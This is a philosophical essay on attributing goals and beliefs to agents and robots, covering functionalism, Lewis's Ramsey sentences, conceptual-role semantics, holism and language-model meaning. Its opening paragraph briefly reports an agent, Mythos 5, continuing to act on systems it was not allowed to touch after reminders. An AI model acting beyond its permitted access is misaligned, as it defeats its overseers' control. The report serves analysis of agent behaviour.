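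This reasoning still relies on assumptions about the planner. An inserted sentence might stop a model by acting as an instruction, without changing any belief. Something like habit may also have affected the model's behaviour. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder. They suspect that it carried on partly because it had already started. Anyone who assumed that the agent always weighs costs and benefits would misread this tendency as a sign that it gave the costs little weight.

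### Underdetermined or indeterminate?

The theorems prove that behaviour underdetermines goals, even if we know everything an agent would do in a given environment. To conclude that goals are indeterminate, we must add that nothing besides behaviour could make one goal the right one. A strict behaviourist accepts this added premise and should say that the three descriptions of the agent that goes left describe a single state of affairs. Anyone who thinks that internal facts matter can say that the descriptions fit three different agents. An engineer might find that one contains a circuit that compares two numbers and selects the action with the higher number, while another has a single wire to the left motor.

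Some of the remaining ambiguity is also harmless. Two robots whose reward functions differ only by potential shaping rank every policy alike from any starting point, so it is natural to say that they have the same goal, written in two ways. By contrast, an agent that wants to go left and one that wants to go right but always fails have different goals.

Examining a system's internals does not automatically settle what its goals are. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it would only if we also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. There could still be a fact about what the person wants. Lewis's interpreter also needs principles that connect the physical facts about Karl with his mind, and those principles could be correct even though we can't get them from observing Karl.

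Suppose that a circuit in the robot holds one voltage for each action and selects the action with the highest voltage. An engineer can describe the voltages as rewards that the robot maximises or, under the reversed goal, as penalties that it maximises, and both descriptions fit the circuit equally well. To choose between them using those principles, we would have to know what else the voltages do, such as whether the robot's learning process raises them after the robot recharges or after it damages itself.

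## Causal role and the difference between a belief and a goal

To find out whether the voltages in the robot's circuit are rewards or penalties, an engineer has to learn what raises them and what else they affect. Functionalism includes such facts in the definition of a mental state. On this view, a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its functional role, which is the pattern of its causes and effects among inputs, outputs and other mental states.

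Behaviourists could not define desires one at a time, because what someone does depends on her beliefs as well. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block explains that functionalists respond by defining mental states in terms of dispositions to act and to enter further mental states, given certain sensory inputs and other mental states. On this view, a system could behave exactly as if it had a goal and still lack the goal, if nothing inside it had the right connections. But the functionalist definitions look circular, because "desire" appears in the definition of "belief" and vice versa. David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the mental terms together.

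### A theory with two mental states

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) begins with a detective who explains a murder to the guests in a country house. He tells them, among other things, that X, Y and Z conspired, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names used this way, but they understand them, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, it follows that X is Plum.

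Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of the same kind. It consists of platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. He admits that nobody ever introduced mental words by telling such a story, but he hypothesizes that they mean what they would have meant if somebody had.

A small theory of the robot illustrates the method. Here, "the belief" means the belief that the charger is under the green lamp, and "the desire" means the desire to reach the charger.

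- Light reaching the camera from a charger under the green lamp causes the belief.
- A low battery causes the desire.
- The belief and the desire together cause the robot to drive to the green lamp, and neither does so alone.

We now replace the two mental terms with variables and assert that something fits them. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

*There are states x and y such that light from a charger under the green lamp causes x, a low battery causes y, and x and y together, but neither alone, cause the robot to drive to the green lamp.*

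This sentence contains no mental words, so the definitions are no longer circular. The robot has the belief if there are two such states and it is in *x*, and it has the desire if it is in *y*. Suppose an engineer finds that the light switches on a memory cell, that a relay closes when the battery is low, and that the motor takes the robot to the green lamp only when the cell is on and the relay is closed. It follows from the definitions that the cell's being on is the belief and the relay's being closed is the desire. Lewis emphasises that we deduce such identities rather than adopt them for simplicity.

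The clauses about causes are essential. If the theory were only that *x* and *y* together make the robot drive, it would be true whether *x* was the cell and *y* the relay or the other way round. Lewis thinks that when two assignments fit a theory equally well, its terms name nothing. Block's example is that current physical theory is so symmetric between protons and antiprotons that a Ramsey definition could not distinguish them.

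Lewis doesn't require a perfect fit. X is still Plum if the detective has the time of one event wrong, and similarly our mental terms name whatever states come closest to fitting most of the platitudes, provided they come close enough. A cell and a relay do not come close to fitting them. Block makes the same point with a machine that satisfies a two-state theory of pain and worry without feeling anything. The machine has artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". A functionalist can answer that such a short theory omits most of what we know about pain.

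### Being a desire, and being a desire for the charger

The small theory defines one belief and one desire, each with its content built in. We can't extend this approach to a person by adding a term for every belief. Block and Fodor (1972) point out in *What Psychological States are Not* that people can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on, with no limit except memory.

They were criticising an earlier form of functionalism, which identified mental states with the states of an abstract machine. Block, in *What is functionalism*, describes a simple example. The machine has two states, and whenever it receives a 1 it switches from one to the other, emitting "Odd" and "Even" in turn. Each state is just a position in this pattern. But such a machine is in only one state at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once, which act together. The theory also divides mental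 states too finely. If you would probably say "damn" on stubbing your toe and I would say "darn", our pains would count as different kinds of state.

To deal with the number of beliefs, Lewis suggests in a footnote that there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions just as temperature in degrees centigrade relates objects to numbers. The platitudes then cover all propositions at once. One platitude might be that someone who wants *p*, and believes that an action would bring *p* about, tends to perform that action.

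The general role of desire explains why a state is a desire rather than a belief, but not why it is a desire for the charger rather than the lamp, just as we can know what temperature is without knowing that the room is at 20 degrees. To explain what the desire is for, a functionalist might appeal to the inferences the state takes part in or to its connections with the world. Block restricts functionalism partly because, if believing that water is wet requires some causal contact with water, two systems with the same functional organisation could differ in what they believe.

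Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes a core of the mind in which perception feeds beliefs, and beliefs and desires together lead to intentions and actions. He credits Ramsey with seeing in 1926 how to model this rigorously. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes beliefs as representing how things are, and desires as representing a state to be achieved or ranking several such states. Beliefs and desires therefore ought to respond differently to evidence. If the robot sees that the charger is no longer under the green lamp, it should stop believing that the charger is there, but it has no reason to stop wanting the charger.

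Functionalists also have an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that goes left while wanting to go right. Part of the role of wanting something is tending to do what one believes will bring it about. A state that always made the agent do the opposite would therefore not be a desire to go right, even if a reversed reward function described it neatly. This follows from the platitudes, not from observation alone, and the platitudes supply the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

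### Changing one state at a time

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. On his definitions, someone desires *p* if she tends to do whatever would bring *p* about if her beliefs were true. She believes *p* if she tends to do whatever would get her what she wants if *p* and her other beliefs were true. These definitions suggest an experiment in which we change one kind of state and leave the other alone. Changing a belief should lead the system to take a different route to the same end, while changing a desire should lead it to pursue a different end.

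The table lists where the robot would drive under several combinations.

| | Believes the charger is under the green lamp | Believes the charger is under the red lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the charger | Green lamp | Red lamp |
| Wants the green lamp | Green lamp | Green lamp |
| Wants the red lamp | Red lamp | Red lamp |

A single intervention may not show whether an inner state is a belief or a desire. If the engineers alter a state and the robot turns from the green lamp to the red one, they may have changed its belief about the charger or given it a desire for the red lamp. To tell which, they can use Stalnaker's supposition that the beliefs are true: whenever they set the state to a new place, they should move the charger there too. If the robot always reaches the charger, the state works like a belief about where the charger is. If they change some other state and the robot passes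 the charger and stops at a lamp, that state works like a desire.

Two cases complicate the test. A robot that wants to reach its charger may also want to reach the red lamp as a means of getting there, and changing that second desire changes only its route. A new belief can also make a system pursue a different end without changing its preferences. Someone who prefers tea but likes coffee will make coffee when she learns that the tea has run out. The test therefore has to cover a range of choices before and after each change, to show whether the order of preference has stayed the same.

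Even a wide range of choices may fit more than one description of an agent's beliefs and goals. Ana and Ben, for example, bet alike because Ben's lower probability for rain offset the higher value he placed on winning in rain. An engineer with access to the agent's inner states can decide between the descriptions by finding out which state a weather forecast changes. But if the agent stores only the product of probability and value, there are no separate states to find, and neither description is more correct than the other.

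The test therefore uses behaviour as well as internal states. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that matching a network's internal features directly to beliefs or desires is too fragile. Functionalists should expect this, since on their view a feature's effects on behaviour are part of what would make it a desire.

### Common sense or science?

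Functionalists disagree about where the roles come from. Lewis takes them from common knowledge. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, take them from a scientific theory of how minds work, which may describe processes that ordinary people have never heard of.

Block argues that common knowledge is too limited to distinguish some mental states. Tannin gives wine a distinctive taste, for example, but few people know the typical causes and effects of that sensation. If two sensations are both this obscure, no platitude distinguishes them, and common-sense functionalism has to treat them as the same. Platitudes can also be wrong. Lewis allows for a few errors, but this makes it more likely that two different states will fit the platitudes equally well.

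Psychofunctionalism has the opposite fault. If having beliefs requires the processing that human psychology describes, then Block's Martians have no beliefs, and he again calls this chauvinism. A psychology that covered every creature with a mind would avoid the chauvinism, but Block doubts that we can know in advance whether such a science is possible.

Psychofunctionalism supports psychologism, since it makes a system's mental states depend on how the system processes information. Common-sense functionalism supports it only in part. On this view, matching behaviour is not enough, because the system must also have inner states with the right connections. But differences in processing do not affect which mental states a system has if they leave intact the roles common sense assigns to those states.

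Whether an artificial system has beliefs and desires can depend on which version of functionalism we accept. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are built around a language model and store representations in ordinary language. Their designers intend these representations to play the roles that common sense assigns to beliefs and desires, so common-sense functionalism implies more or less directly that language agents have both. A psychofunctionalist may reject this conclusion because the agents' internal workings are so different from ours.

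### How much of the role is enough?

Cappelen and Dever ask whether language models have desires, using a list by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Five of its eight items describe what a creature that desires *p* typically does:

- It is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring *p* about.
- It is disposed to be pleased when *p* seems true and displeased when it seems false.
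- It is disposed to believe that *p* is good.
- It is disposed to attend to reasons to have *p*.
- Information that bears on whether *p* is true tends to capture its attention.

The other three features describe what creatures usually want: what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. No single feature is necessary. A state is a desire if it has enough of these features, and the theory leaves "enough" vague.

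Cappelen and Dever treat conversation as evidence that a model has mental states, but they are not functionalists, since they do not claim that any functional role constitutes having those states. They treat the list as a source of objections and take up the one about pleasure. The objection is that if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure and a language model can't feel any, then it has no desires. They reply that people have dispassionate desires too. A runner, for example, may want to finish another 50-kilometre race but take no pleasure in having finished it. They also suggest that pleasure may matter only because it motivates, in which case a model could be motivated in some other way. If neither reply succeeds, they are willing to conclude that models do feel pleasure. This last move is by far the weakest, since it uses contested evidence for desires to establish an even more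 contested claim.

The disposition to act is most relevant to identifying a system's goals, because it is what the intervention test examines. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Its answer is tentative, because the models' behaviour in games suggests plans of the right kind but is not decisive.

Yet the disposition to act is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wishing that one had never been born, which no action could bring about. It also describes Dennis Stampe's case of a nervous tennis player whose belief that serving a certain way will make her double-fault disposes her to serve that way. If she came to believe this of a different serve, she might be drawn to that one instead. Her behaviour would then pass the test for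 a desire to double-fault, although she dreads it.

One response is to require that a desire have the function of producing the action, a function her belief lacks. Another is to check the rest of the list, since she takes no pleasure in double-faulting and does not think it good. For a machine with no pleasures and no opinions about what is good, we can appeal only to function or attention. Chalmers expects that explaining AI systems may require new and more precise categories in place of belief, desire and even goal. Using such categories seems better than arguing about whether a state with three of Schroeder's features has enough of them to be a desire.

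### The little men in the head

Block's best-known objection to functionalism is that it attributes minds to systems that have none. He imagines a body like yours whose hollow head contains a group of little men. Signals from the sense organs turn on lights inside the head, buttons there control the muscles, and a card on a board shows the current state of the whole system. Each man has one simple task, such as pressing a particular button and changing the card to M when the card reads G and a particular light goes on. Together, the men carry out a complete machine table that describes you. In another version, a billion people in China do the same job by radio for an hour.

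If functionalism is true, this system has every mental state that you have. Block finds this absurd, especially for pain and other experiences. Hilary Putnam had tried to rule out such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot have parts that are organised like creatures that feel pain. Block replies by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships in ways that imitate electrons and protons. If matter made of these ships gradually replaced the matter in your body, you would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before.

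The objection is less damaging for beliefs and goals. Block himself considers a version in which the little men carry out the basic operations of human psychology, and one of them might put a sentence-like object into storage. If psychologists discover that remembering something consists in storing such an object, he allows that we may have reason to say that this system remembers, though he still doubts whether it feels anything.

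The two versions also differ on the intervention test. In the first, a single card stands for everything you believe and want at that moment. To change one belief, the men would have to search an astronomical number of cards for one that differed from the current card only in that belief. In the second, they could replace one stored sentence. Anyone who requires separate states for belief and desire therefore has a reason to accept that the second system has beliefs and to be less sure that the first does, without relying on the intuition that little men cannot add up to a mind.

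### Could a rock want something?

The other objection is that functional roles are too easy to fill. Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing a rock, so over seven minutes it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore define "A" as any total state the rock has in the odd minutes, and "B" as any it has in the even ones. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. If Putnam is right, and implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind.

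Chalmers answers that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence. To implement the automaton, it would have to move from A to B whenever it was in A, even in slightly different surroundings, and obey the rules for any states that did not come up in those seven minutes. He admits that these conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because an object with a clock that runs reliably through its states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it satisfies them for every automaton without inputs.

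An automaton without inputs is a poor model of a believer because it cannot receive evidence. For the cell in the robot to be a belief about the charger, light from the charger would have to change the cell, and changing the cell would have to redirect the wheels in a way that depended on what the robot wanted. Neither a clock nor a rock with a dial meets both conditions, since light does not change how the clock runs and turning the dial does not send the rock towards the red lamp.

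We also have to say which events count as inputs and outputs. Block observes that if any events count, a rich enthusiast could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits matched the pattern of his own mind. But if we insist on eyes and limbs, we exclude creatures with different bodies. Block doubts that any description avoids both errors. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of mind, but less so for an account of a particular robot, where we can specify the camera as the source of inputs and the wheels as the source of outputs.

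Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done, because over a finite time any open system goes through the same states as the automaton. This may have some force for conscious experience, if only what actually happens in a system can affect how it feels. It is much less plausible for desire, because wanting tea involves being ready to look in another cupboard if the first is empty. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises the narrower problem that one system may implement several automata at once. If two of them fitted the robot equally well but implied different goals, Lewis would have to say that "the robot's goal" referred to nothing.

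### Where does the robot keep the charger?

The intervention test can distinguish the robot that steers towards green light from the robot with the permanently wrong map, although both robots make the same trips.

The engineers can make the steering robot's G respond to red light, and the robot will then drive to the red lamp. But they can find no other state that would redirect the robot without changing its goal. Nothing in it records where the charger is, so a belief that the charger is at the green lamp cannot be why it drives there. If it wants anything, it wants the lamp. Someone who thinks that desires must be able to combine with different beliefs may conclude that the robot has only a reflex.

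In the other robot, the engineers can move the mark on the map to the red lamp and put the charger there too, and the robot drives to the lamp and recharges. This works for any place in the room, so the mark guides action as a belief about the charger would. But no experience ever changes the mark. A functionalist who accepts a near fit can still call it a belief, since people sometimes hold on to beliefs against all the evidence. Lewis's treatment of the faulty calculator supports this if other robots of the same model correct their maps, because this robot's mark is then a belief that has failed to update. If no robot of this model ever corrects its map, the mark could equally be part of the goal, as a standing instruction to go to the marked place.

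The case that the mark stands for the charger is strongest if the robot corrects the map by itself. Suppose it finds no power under the green lamp, erases the mark, searches the room and makes a new mark under the red lamp. It then has a state that changes in response to evidence and a lasting drive, which together determine its route. But the mark might stand for the charger or only for a place where the battery fills up, because the engineers have always moved the two together.

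## Conceptual role as the source of content

If a robot erases and redraws a mark on its map as the evidence changes, the mark works like a belief about where something is. We can find out what that thing is by looking at more of the mark's causes and effects. According to conceptual-role semantics, a state has its content because of the role it plays in perception, inference and decision. The mark would be about a charger if the robot reasoned with it as one reasons about chargers.

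Block traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its recent form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field. The view extends the older idea that a word's meaning is its use in communication, by including what a symbol does inside a brain or a computer. Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987) derives the meanings of words from the thoughts they can express, the contents of thoughts from the concepts that make them up, and the content of a concept from its functional role in a person's psychology.

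A thought's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that bear on what it is about, which are those involved in inference, decision and the like. It includes such effects that the thought would have had in other circumstances. A happy thought might also strengthen the immune system, but that effect is not part of its conceptual role. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on diners but not the amusement they may give to penguins. The conceptual-role theory goes further than functionalism about attitudes because it also uses roles to explain content.

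Field gave one precise version, on which two sentences have the same role for a thinker if she would give them the same probability conditional on every other sentence. Nobody could reason this way in full. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities, roughly one for each combination of evidence (2³⁰).

### Why "and" is easier than "cow"

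The view works best for logical words. Two rules give the role of "and":

- From *p* and *q* separately, infer *p and q*.
- From *p and q*, infer *p*, and likewise infer *q*.

Suppose a stranger uses the symbol # according to these rules, and finds the inferences compelling without deriving them from anything else. We can translate # as "and" without knowing where she lives or what she has seen. It can't mean "or", because then she would be willing to infer *p # q* from *p* alone. A second symbol, \*, that obeyed the same rules couldn't play a different part in her reasoning, because she could infer *p* and *q* from *p # q*, and then *p \* q* from those, and she could get from *p \* q* back to *p # q* in the same way.

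The view also seems to fit some scientific terms, although they have no such simple rules. Students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together, by using *F* = *ma* and similar equations to solve problems, rather than from definitions in more familiar words.

"Cow" is harder, because we can infer "animal" from it but also from "horse". Adding that a cow is a grown-up calf doesn't help, since a horse is a grown-up foal. Block makes this point about cats, which are grown-up kittens, and dogs, which are grown-up puppies. If we ignore the spelling of the words, as we must when we describe a role, the two sets of inferences have the same pattern. A theorist could treat "feline" and "canine" as basic terms with meanings of their own, but would then need something besides conceptual role to explain those meanings.

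Adding that cows moo raises two problems. This seems to be a fact about cows rather than part of the meaning of "cow", and "moo" would itself need a role that distinguished it from "neigh". Adding what cows look like raises a similar problem, because it is hard to justify counting an animal's appearance but not its noise. The more such facts a theorist includes, the closer she comes to making every belief about cows part of the meaning of "cow". The alternative is to include cows themselves in the role.

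### Twin Earth

In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave a famous reason to think that content depends partly on something outside the head. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. When someone on Earth thinks "Water is greenish", her duplicate on Twin Earth has a thought with the same inner role, but the Earth thought seems to be about H₂O and the Twin Earth thought about XYZ. If so, inner role does not determine what a thought is about.

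In Block's version, each duplicate notices that his trousers are on fire, thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps into the nearest pool. The same explanation seems to cover both jumps. Block therefore distinguishes *wide* content, which depends on what the thinker's words or concepts refer to, from *narrow* content, which physical duplicates always share.

Two thoughts can also differ in narrow content when their wide content, as Block uses the term here, is the same. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" or "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he attributes the same danger to the same man. He will leap aside if he thinks the first, but he may stay where he is if he thinks the second and has forgotten that he is Ned Block.

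On Block's account, narrow content also determines what a concept would refer to in each environment. The concept that refers to H₂O here would have referred to XYZ if the thinker had grown up on Twin Earth, just as "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

Jerry Fodor doubted that this shared factor is a kind of content, and accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Taking being coloured away from redness, for example, does not leave a colourless redness. Block answers that he only needs the shared factor to help determine meaning, and that the remaining dispute is about the word "content". The dispute matters more for goals, however, because a goal is something that a system can achieve or fail to achieve, and the narrow content of a desire for water does not specify which liquid would satisfy it.

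### Two factors or one long arm

Two-factor theories combine the inner role with a separate account of reference, such as a causal theory. The referential factor explains what "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have in common, and the inner factor explains how Lois Lane can believe one without the other. This division also answers an objection of Fodor's. He argued that if the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a set of procedures for handling symbols, it would be like instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library. Following them would lead only to more words. Two-factor theorists agree that such procedures don't connect the name with the man, and they use the referential factor to explain that connection.

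Harman prefers a single-factor account in which conceptual roles extend into the world, so a concept is the concept *red* partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. Block calls these roles "long-armed" and his own, which stop at the skin, "short-armed".

Long-armed roles need some adjustment to yield the right contents. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water". At that moment, XYZ is the liquid she perceives and acts on, so her message would seem to be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he appeals to the substance she normally uses "water" for. A person can also refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if he misunderstood most of it. To account for this, the long-armed role would have to include the chain of speakers that connects him to ancient Greece.

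Block objects that Harman's long-armed roles, which extend into the world, already include a theory of reference. Dividing them at the skin gives the two factors, an inner role and reference. In a 1987 paper Block concluded that the long-armed and two-factor approaches were equivalent, but he later withdrew this. They are equivalent only if meaning does not depend on every inference. If it does, a two-factor theorist can say that every inference affects the inner factor but not reference, whereas a single long-armed role would most naturally change as a whole.

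### What keeps the factors together?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask what would stop the two factors of meaning, inferential role and truth conditions, from combining in absurd ways. For example, a sentence might play the same part in our reasoning as "Water is greenish" but have a truth value that depends only on whether 3 is prime. Block replies that anyone who accepts both inferential roles and truth conditions can ask what limits their combinations, whether or not they consider them two factors of meaning. Block's reply is fair, but a two-factor theorist should still want an answer.

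Block argues in his earlier paper that the inner role settles what kind of fact determines reference, but not the reference itself. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke, in which Moses turns out to have been an Egyptian fig merchant who made up the stories about himself. Most people would then say that Moses existed but did not do what the Bible describes. Their readiness to say this is part of the name's inner role, and because of it the name refers to the person from whom our use of it descends, not to whoever fits the stories.

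The inner role of "water" might similarly require it to refer to whatever liquid the thinker has been dealing with. "Water is greenish" would then have to be about some liquid, which rules out prime numbers. But this answer depends on how the thinker would treat unusual cases. A simple robot may have no tendency to classify them either way, in which case its inner states would place much weaker limits on what they could refer to.

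### If every inference counts

It is hard to find the right inferences for "cow", and one response is to include them all. This is holism, on which the content of a belief depends on its place in a whole theory or even a whole system of beliefs. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* uses the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" to illustrate the problem. Suppose you accept the sentence and later reject it. The change alters what you infer from it, so the sentence you now reject no longer means what it did when you accepted it. It is then hard to see how you could have changed your mind. Two people could not disagree about Bernini either, because the difference in their beliefs would give their sentences different meanings. Even agreement would be rare, because any two people differ in some related beliefs.

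Holism also threatens generalisations in psychology, such as the claim that believing oneself to be in danger releases adrenalin. If no two people have exactly the same belief about danger, there is no single belief for the claim to be about.

One argument that leads many people to holism starts from Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. An analytic truth, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", holds because of meaning alone. A synthetic truth also depends on how things are, as "Bachelors dislike commitment" would if it were true. Without the distinction, the argument goes, we have no principled way to separate the inferences that give a word its meaning from the rest, so all of them must count. Block rejects this last step, since the lack of an exact number of hairs separating bald men from others does not mean that everyone is bald.

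Someone who accepts holism can try to accommodate its consequences in several ways. Harman and Block have suggested replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. If you change your mind about Bernini, what you reject is then at least very similar to what you used to accept. Lewis suggested that a state need only fit most of a role. If three inferences are closely tied to "if", a thinker who accepts any two of them might still mean *if*, and could then disagree with others about the third. But as with Lewis's definitions of mental states, a looser fit makes it more likely that several meanings will qualify.

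A psychological law can apply to every goal without mentioning any particular one. An example is the platitude that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Such a law could hold even if no two people ever shared a goal, but it would be little help to an engineer who wants to know whether a robot still has the goal it had last week. She needs a standard for when two goals are similar enough, and Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions of similarity or how they combine.

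### The rattling snake

In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore present a different argument, which they think reveals a fundamental problem in the theory of meaning. It starts from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on its grammar and the meanings of its words. They regard this principle as non-negotiable because it explains how a language can express endlessly many thoughts, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

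Block illustrates Fodor and Lepore's argument with the phrase "rattling snake" in place of their "brown cow". If you believe that rattling snakes are dangerous, you infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", but you might not infer it from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake". So the role of the phrase seems to depend on your beliefs about rattling snakes as well as on the roles of its two words. If meanings are compositional and roles are not, meanings can't be roles.

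They think probabilities do not help because the chances that a snake is dangerous and that a rattling thing is dangerous do not determine the chance that a rattling snake is. To take invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 snakes and 1,000 rattling things, and 20 things are both. Of these 20, 18 are dangerous, and nothing else is. The chance that a snake is dangerous is then 1.8%, and so is the chance for a rattling thing, but the chance for a rattling snake is 90%.

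A defender of conceptual role semantics could say that only analytic inferences contribute to meaning, because these do seem to be compositional. For example, we can infer "animal" from "brown cow" because we can infer it from "cow". But this reply requires the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. It also looks circular to explain meaning by inferences that hold because of meaning. Fodor and Lepore conclude that we must give up compositionality, Quine's rejection of the distinction, or the view that conceptual roles determine meaning.

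Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replies that roles are compositional even if every inference counts. Inferential roles belong first to sentences, and we construct a word's role from theirs. We can let the role of "snake" include the roles of all the sentences that contain it. It then includes the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous", so the role of the phrase depends on the roles of its words. The same reply works for Field's probabilistic theory, on which the role of "This snake is dangerous" includes its high probability given that the thing is rattling.

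This answers the argument as Fodor and Lepore state it, but makes compositionality almost trivial. If someone had to learn the role of every sentence containing "snake" before she knew the word, she could not use the word to understand new sentences. Block accepts that explaining how people understand new sentences requires a further theory of how they represent the meanings of words. His reply removes the inconsistency but does not provide the explanation for which Fodor and Lepore insisted on compositionality.

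Block also denies that holism would make "Rattling snakes are dangerous" analytic. On his view, inferences give a word its narrow meaning, and narrow meanings are neither true nor false, so they cannot be true because of meaning. Even "Water is a liquid" could be false on a planet where "water" refers to H₂O but most of the things people call "liquids" are slippery, granular solids. People who draw different inferences can still disagree because their words refer to the same things. If you used to think that toads cause warts and now deny it, your inferences have changed, but both beliefs are about toads and warts.

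Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, agrees that holistic roles are compositional, but thinks that only a non-holistic version of inferential role semantics is plausible. His reply, which does not depend on narrow meaning, is that an inference is part of what "dog" means when someone must be prepared to make it in order to mean *dog*. Such an inference need not be valid, let alone valid because of meaning alone. A theorist can therefore select some inferences as essential to a meaning without calling them analytic.

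Boghossian adds that anyone who believes in definite facts about meaning has to accept some analytic inferences. If "dog" and "shmog" mean the same, we can infer "This is a shmog" from "This is a dog" because of meaning alone. Fodor and Lepore accept such inferences even for theories that explain meaning by ties to the world, so they cannot be a special problem for conceptual roles. By his account, Fodor and Lepore answered that Quine had refuted a different idea, that accepting certain inferences is part of meaning what we do by our words. Boghossian points out that in this reply they simply deny the view under discussion, which would make the argument from compositionality unnecessary.

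Ten years later, McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, showed that a theory can derive the troublesome inference without building in whole sentences. It could let "brown" lead to "dangerous" only where "is a cow" accompanies it. The theory would need only finitely many such clauses, because a brain stores finitely many beliefs. It would need none for a language with "if" and "and", where the speaker's belief that anything brown and a cow is dangerous already licenses the inference. This last point also helps opponents of holism, because the inference can then come from a belief about brown cows rather than from the meanings of "brown" and "cow".

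The replies successfully rebut the claim that compositionality refutes conceptual-role semantics. But they do not show which inferences fix a meaning, and Boghossian says that nobody has come close to plausibly specifying them.

### A framework without the details

Block calls the view "more of a framework for a theory than a theory". Its supporters disagree about whether roles consist of the inferences people actually make or those they ought to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* lists Block, Field and Harman among the naturalists and Robert Brandom among those who favour norms. If actual inferences count, roles will include common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy. If only correct inferences count, we need an account of correctness that doesn't already rely on what the states mean.

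Kripke's addition example shows how hard it is for a functional-role theory to distinguish a mistake from a different meaning. Suppose someone answers "5" when asked for 57 + 65. She may mean addition and have made a mistake, or she may mean an odd function that agrees with addition everywhere except here. Her disposition to correct herself may not settle which she means, because she might also make mistakes in her corrections. Some philosophers doubt that any set of dispositions could settle it. Functional-role theories of goals face the same problem, since a robot that drives to the wrong place may have failed to reach its goal or may have been pursuing a different one.

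Block compares the conceptual-role view to causal theories of reference, whose central idea seems right even though no detailed version is widely accepted. This is a reasonable case for continuing to work on conceptual roles, but it does not yet justify trusting any particular conclusion about what a state means.

### Learning roles from text

Language models trained only on text are a good test case because they learn a great deal about how words relate to one another without perceiving what the words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such models cannot acquire meaning. They imagined an octopus that learns to use two people's words by eavesdropping on their conversation, and argued that its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it find one.

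Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. Their example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. We understand the term without having considered all these possible stamps, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, we knew at once that they could buy stamps. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has therefore learned part of the concept's role.

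On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to work out what it means. We can't work this out from its architecture, training data or training objective. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, or which colours are closer to which. In other research, a few examples linking words to the world were enough for models to align their internal structure with the real one. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements reveal gravity because gravity produced them.

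They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not others, and they do not claim that models have everything that people have. The octopus lacks whatever depends on seeing coconuts, but it may know other parts of the concept of a coconut.

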